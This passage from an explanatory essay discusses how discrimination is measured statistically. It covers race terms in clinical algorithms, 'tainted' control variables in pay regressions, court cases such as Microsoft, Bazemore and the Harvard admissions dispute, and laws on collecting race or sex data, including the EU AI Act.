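Critics of race terms argue that they present the effects of unequal treatment as biological differences. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports the objection that these corrections generally lack a robust scientific basis, and says that the kidney multiplier delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. Removing a race term from future tests does not compensate people it has already harmed. Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race Based Lung Function Assessments* (2025) describes a call to remedy past harms, especially for workers whose disability payments may have been too low because race-based equations understated their impairment.

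Defenders reply that deleting race can leave the same patients worse off. Without it, the cancer algorithm would recommend fewer Black patients for screening. Zink and colleagues agree that some race terms rest on dubious data or racist beliefs, so they argue for testing each term rather than keeping them all. They also warn that a race term may do harm if the algorithm predicts a biased outcome. An algorithm that predicts medical costs, for instance, could use race to rank Black patients even lower, because they cost less than equally ill patients of other races.

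The same change to a score can help patients in one decision and hurt them in another. A lower estimate of lung function can bring a Black veteran more compensation but disqualify a Black applicant from firefighting. Surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend lung-cancer surgery for Black patients, which could deny some patients a cure and spare others a dangerous operation.

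Even an accurate race term applies a group's average to everyone in it. The cancer algorithm discounts a Black patient's family history even if she knows exactly which relatives had the disease and when. A clinic could instead record how much each patient knows about her family history, just as a laboratory can measure cystatin C. Both take extra work, and until clinics do that work, leaving race out of the formula may give Black patients less accurate results.

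## Court cases in which race or sex was recorded and experts still disagreed

In several American cases, experts for both sides knew everyone's race or sex and still disagreed, mostly because they controlled for different variables. A researcher who cannot separate discrimination from legitimate differences can publish a range of estimates, but a judge has to rule for one side, so the outcome often depends on which side must prove what.

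### Pay and the tainted variable

Suppose an employer has 100 men and 100 women, and pays $60,000 for every junior post and $80,000 for every senior post. Based on their work alone, 60 of the men and 40 of the women deserve senior posts. The employer promotes all 60 men but only 20 of the 40 women.

| | Men | Women | Women, if promoted fairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| In senior posts | 60 | 20 | 40 |
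| In junior posts | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Average pay | $72,000 | $64,000 | $68,000 |

Discrimination therefore costs women an average of $4,000 a year. Neither of the obvious regressions finds this figure:

```
rank left out:    pay = 72,000 − 8,000 × woman
rank included:    pay = 60,000 + 20,000 × senior + 0 × woman
```

Leaving rank out produces an estimate twice the true penalty, because it counts the whole difference in promotions as unfair. Controlling for rank reduces the estimate to zero, because men and women of the same rank earn the same. Rank is a "tainted variable" because the employer's discrimination helped to determine it. Controlling for it is the same kind of error as included-variable bias in lending studies.

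The employer's files would look identical whether 60 women had deserved promotion, which would make the first regression right, or only 20, which would make the second right.

Henry Farber, a Princeton economist, faced this problem as an expert for women who sued Microsoft. As Judge James Robart recounts in *Moussouris v. Microsoft Corp* (2018), the pay gap among technical employees shrank as Farber added controls:

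| What the compared employees have in common | Women's pay relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.6% lower |
| Experience, age, year and location | 7.4% lower |
| The above, performance review and field of work | 6.3% lower |
| The above and job title | 2.8% lower |

Farber warned that the last figure might understate the gap, because Microsoft tended to place women at lower levels. He also found that women were 2.1 percentage points less likely than men to move up a pay level. Either discrimination or an unrecorded difference in skill would produce this pattern, so it does not prove that discrimination affected job titles. The women had also accused Microsoft of bias in performance reviews, so by their account even the 6.3% figure controls for a biased measure.

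Microsoft asked Robart to exclude Farber's analysis because it left out some of the company's job and pay levels. Robart refused, accepting that Farber had good reasons to leave them out. One omitted variable was an employee's pay band. Controlling for it would have meant comparing women's pay with the pay of men who earn about the same.

Microsoft's expert, Ali Saad, compared promotions among very similar employees by dividing the engineers into nearly 59,000 pools. Almost 60% of the pools contained no women and another 8% contained only women, so about two thirds could not be used to compare the sexes. The remaining pools still showed a statistically significant shortfall in women's promotions. Robart admitted this analysis too, without deciding which expert was right.

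Courts sometimes accept rank as a control in pay studies, even though biased promotions could affect it. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (Pratt, 1988), female doctors on a medical school's faculty objected to controlling for academic rank in a study of their pay. The appeals court required the control because the trial judge had found that the school promoted people on merit and the women had dropped their claim about promotions before the trial. But people can drop a claim because they lack evidence, even if discrimination occurred.

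Judges on the same court can disagree as well. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression and Advanced Statistical Models* (2025), written for American judges, describes a 1996 case about whether a study of university pay should have controlled for performance. The main opinion treated this as a factual question for a trial. One judge suggested that omitting performance made the study inadmissible, and another suggested that omitting it was correct.

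### Missing variables after Bazemore

Until 1965, North Carolina's agricultural advice service had a separate branch for Black staff, whom it paid less. Black employees later sued. Their regressions compared people with the same job title, education and length of service, and showed Black employees earning $331 a year less than white ones in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. An appeals court refused to accept the regressions as evidence of discrimination because they omitted other influences on pay, such as differences between counties.

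In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), all the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that it was a mistake to refuse to consider a regression just because it left out some variables. "Normally, failure to include variables will affect the analysis' probativeness, not its admissibility," Justice William Brennan wrote. Plaintiffs need only show that discrimination is more likely than not, and an incomplete regression can help them do so. Brennan allowed that some regressions might be too incomplete to admit.

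A court can use the other evidence in a case to judge whether an omission matters. Here, the government presented evidence that Black employees were not concentrated in the counties that contributed least to salaries, so differences between counties could hardly explain the racial gap. The employer's expert found a gap of $384 for 1975, which rose to $475 after controlling for the service's performance rankings. If that estimate is right, poor performance did not explain Black employees' lower pay. But the second regression was missing a fifth of the data, and the expert could not explain the increase. Because the regressions compared people with the same job title, they would also have missed any discrimination in promotions.

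The court in *Sobel* read *Bazemore* as requiring employers who object to a missing variable to show that it affects pay and is related to sex, so that including it would reduce the apparent discrimination. The medical school had argued that experience and publications measured productivity imperfectly, and that this must exaggerate discrimination because men scored higher on both. Pratt replied that nobody could tell which sex the imperfect measures put at a disadvantage.

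Either side could be right, depending on the kind of imperfection. Suppose everyone earns $1,000 for each point of true productivity, men score 10 points higher than women on a rough measure of it, and half the variation in scores within each sex is random noise. The regression will then attribute only $5,000 of any pay gap to productivity:

| Men's true lead in productivity | Actual pay gap | What the regression finds |
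|---|---|---|
| 10 points | $10,000 | Women underpaid by $5,000 |
| 5 points | $5,000 | No discrimination |
| None | None | Women overpaid by $5,000 |

The employer pays fairly in every row. The school's argument holds only in the first row, where the measure is noisy but treats both sexes alike. In the other two, the measure undervalues women.

Despite *Bazemore*, an employer can still win if a judge considers an omission from the statistical analysis serious. In 2020 an administrative law judge rejected the Labor Department's claim that Oracle underpaid women and minorities. According to NT Lakis' *Pay Discrimination Ruling by ALJ in Oracle May Prompt OFCCP to Rethink*, the judge found that the department had omitted factors the company used to set pay. In its *Statement by OFCCP Director Craig Leen Regarding Updates Between OFCCP and Oracle* (2020), the department announced that it would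 not appeal, and attributed much of the decision to the judge's view of the witnesses and a lack of supporting qualitative evidence.

A regression that omits a factor the company used may misdescribe how the company set pay, but including the factor does not make the factor fair. Seyfarth's *Developments In Equal Pay Litigation* (2026) describes a case against KPMG in which the plaintiffs' expert found a significant pay gap between men and women. The gap was no longer significant when the company's expert sorted employees into specialised job categories. Sorting employees this way corrects the comparison if the jobs really differ and people entered them fairly, but it hides discrimination if the company steered women into the lower-paid categories.

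### Harvard's personal rating

Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group that opposes race-conscious admissions, sued Harvard in 2014. It claimed that Harvard discriminated against Asian American applicants, and also challenged Harvard's use of race to admit more Black and Hispanic students. Economists for both sides analysed the same records from six admissions cycles, which included applicants' race.

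Harvard's admissions staff rated applicants on academic work, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities. For the personal rating, they judged traits such as kindness, courage and leadership from essays, recommendation letters and interviews. On average, Asian American applicants had higher academic ratings than white applicants but lower personal ratings.

Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University, SFFA's expert, left the personal rating out of his main model because he considered it tainted. SFFA argued in its post-trial brief that Harvard penalised Asian Americans in the personal rating itself, as well as in the overall rating and the final decision. If so, controlling for the personal rating would hide part of the penalty, as controlling for rank did in the pay example.

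Harvard's expert, David Card of the University of California, Berkeley, included the personal rating in his model of admissions. The rating contains information from essays and letters that no other column in the data captures. If white applicants had stronger letters on average, a model without the rating would make that difference look like discrimination. Economists who supported Harvard on appeal made this argument in the *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics* (2020).

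In a later paper, Arcidiacono and Kinsler, who both worked for SFFA on the case, estimated that being Asian American lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 1 percentage point on average. Without this penalty, Harvard would have admitted Asian Americans at a 19% higher rate. Controlling for the personal rating reduced the penalty by less than half. Card's model, which included the rating, showed no statistically significant penalty.

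| | Personal rating left out | Personal rating included |
|---|---|---|
| Arcidiacono's approach | Penalty of about 1 point | Penalty more than half as large |
| Card's approach | Small but statistically significant penalty | No statistically significant penalty |

The rating mattered under both approaches, but the experts also disagreed about which applicants to include and how to model admissions. Arcidiacono's main analysis excluded recruited athletes, children of alumni and staff, and some other applicants whom Harvard favoured. Card included them because they competed for the same places, and he estimated a separate model for each year.

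Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2019). According to The Harvard Crimson's *The Harvard Admissions Lawsuit Decision, Analyzed* (2019), she called both experts' models viable but preferred a modified version of Card's, in which the effect of race could vary with an applicant's socioeconomic status. That version showed no statistically significant penalty for Asian Americans.

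Burroughs accepted that the recorded characteristics did not fully explain Asian Americans' lower personal ratings. She thought teachers' and counsellors' letters might account for some of the difference, and that unconscious bias among admissions staff might have contributed. But she did not find that Harvard had discriminated intentionally. She also kept the rating in her preferred model, so any bias in it counted as a legitimate difference between applicants.

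Evidence from outside the regressions helped Harvard. Harvard Magazine's *Full Report* (2019) recounts that Burroughs noted SFFA had not produced any admissions file showing racial hostility, or identified an Asian American applicant who would have been admitted but for an unfairly low personal rating. This is good evidence against open hostility but weaker evidence against a small average penalty, because if Harvard's staff rated many applicants slightly too low, no single file would necessarily look wrong.

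An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2020. The Washington Times (2020) quotes Judge Sandra Lynch as saying that the estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero in five of the six admissions cycles and positive in two. But testing each year separately is a weak way to detect a small effect. If each year's estimate were a penalty of 0.4 points with a standard error of 0.3, no single year would be significant, but the six-year average would be more than three standard errors from zero.

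Harvard could have learned more by having staff re-rate a sample of files with names and other signs of race removed. If the gap in personal ratings had shrunk, that would have been evidence of bias among the staff. If it had not, the teachers who wrote the letters might still have been biased, and someone would have had to decide whether Harvard was entitled to rely on their letters.

### What the Supreme Court left undecided

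In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that Harvard's race-conscious admissions programme was unlawful. The majority objected that the programme had no measurable goals or end point, relied on racial stereotypes and disadvantaged some applicants because of their race. On the last point, it cited a lower court's finding that Harvard's consideration of race had reduced the number of Asian Americans admitted by 11.1%.

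That figure compares Harvard's actual admissions with a policy that ignored race for everyone. It does not measure whether staff gave Asian Americans lower personal ratings than equally strong white applicants. The justices did not decide whether the rating was tainted, choose between Card's model and Arcidiacono's, or overturn the finding that Harvard had not intentionally discriminated against Asian Americans.

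The Court also allowed universities to consider an applicant's account of how race had affected their life, if they treat it as evidence of the applicant's own character or abilities. A rating based on such an essay could reflect the applicant's courage, the reader's attitude to the applicant's race, or both. An economist studying future admissions would therefore face much the same choice as Card and Arcidiacono about whether to control for the rating.

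SFFA has since had a similar dispute with the US Naval Academy. Gurrea, Dutra and Schwartz (2025) report in *Litigating the Impact of Race* that the court found SFFA's model had omitted many factors the Academy considered, a criticism Gurrea had made as an expert in the case. They argue that non-statistical evidence can reveal such omissions. Testimony about how an admissions office works can identify the factors it uses, but it may not show whether staff assessed them fairly.

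### Rules for people who build decision systems

Someone who builds or audits a decision system may not be allowed to record race or sex. Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2020), in *Awareness in Practice*, found that American law required mortgage lenders to collect both but largely prohibited other consumer lenders from doing so, except when testing themselves. Many large employers also had to collect demographic data.

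Missing records of race can make it hard to compensate the right people. In 2013 federal agencies found that Ally Financial had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers for car loans. The company had no record of borrowers' race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated it from surnames and addresses, and some white borrowers received compensation by mistake.

In the European Union, data protection law generally prohibits the processing of especially sensitive data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and university admissions. These providers must examine their data for bias, and may process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct it. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic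 or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, avoid passing it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age do not count as especially sensitive data, so ordinary data protection rules apply to them.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems rather than supply them. More people could then measure gaps between groups, but they would still have to determine which variables may legitimately explain those gaps.

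*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) explains that EU courts treat some variables as inseparable from a protected attribute. For example, the EU's highest court has treated a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination. Direct discrimination requires no intent, and the law allows very few justifications for it. Variables less closely tied to the attribute usually raise a question of indirect discrimination, which is easier to justify.

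Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, suggest that experts could help courts classify variables. In their example, a job applicant's political views affect where the applicant lives and whether they do community service. They treat the address as a proxy and community service as an acceptable reason to prefer an applicant. Experts may well agree about an address, but in the Harvard case two leading economists disagreed about a rating even though both knew its sources.

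American federal policy has moved away from disparate-impact claims. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate-impact rules for organisations receiving federal money. The EEOC has proposed withdrawing its guidelines and has moved to close its disparate-impact investigations. Trump had already revoked the order banning discrimination by federal contractors, which the Labor Department had enforced against Oracle.

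Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, and none of these actions changes the ban on intentional discrimination. The women who sued Microsoft and the group that sued Harvard both alleged unequal treatment, so disputes over tainted variables will continue even if federal agencies stop pursuing disparate impact.
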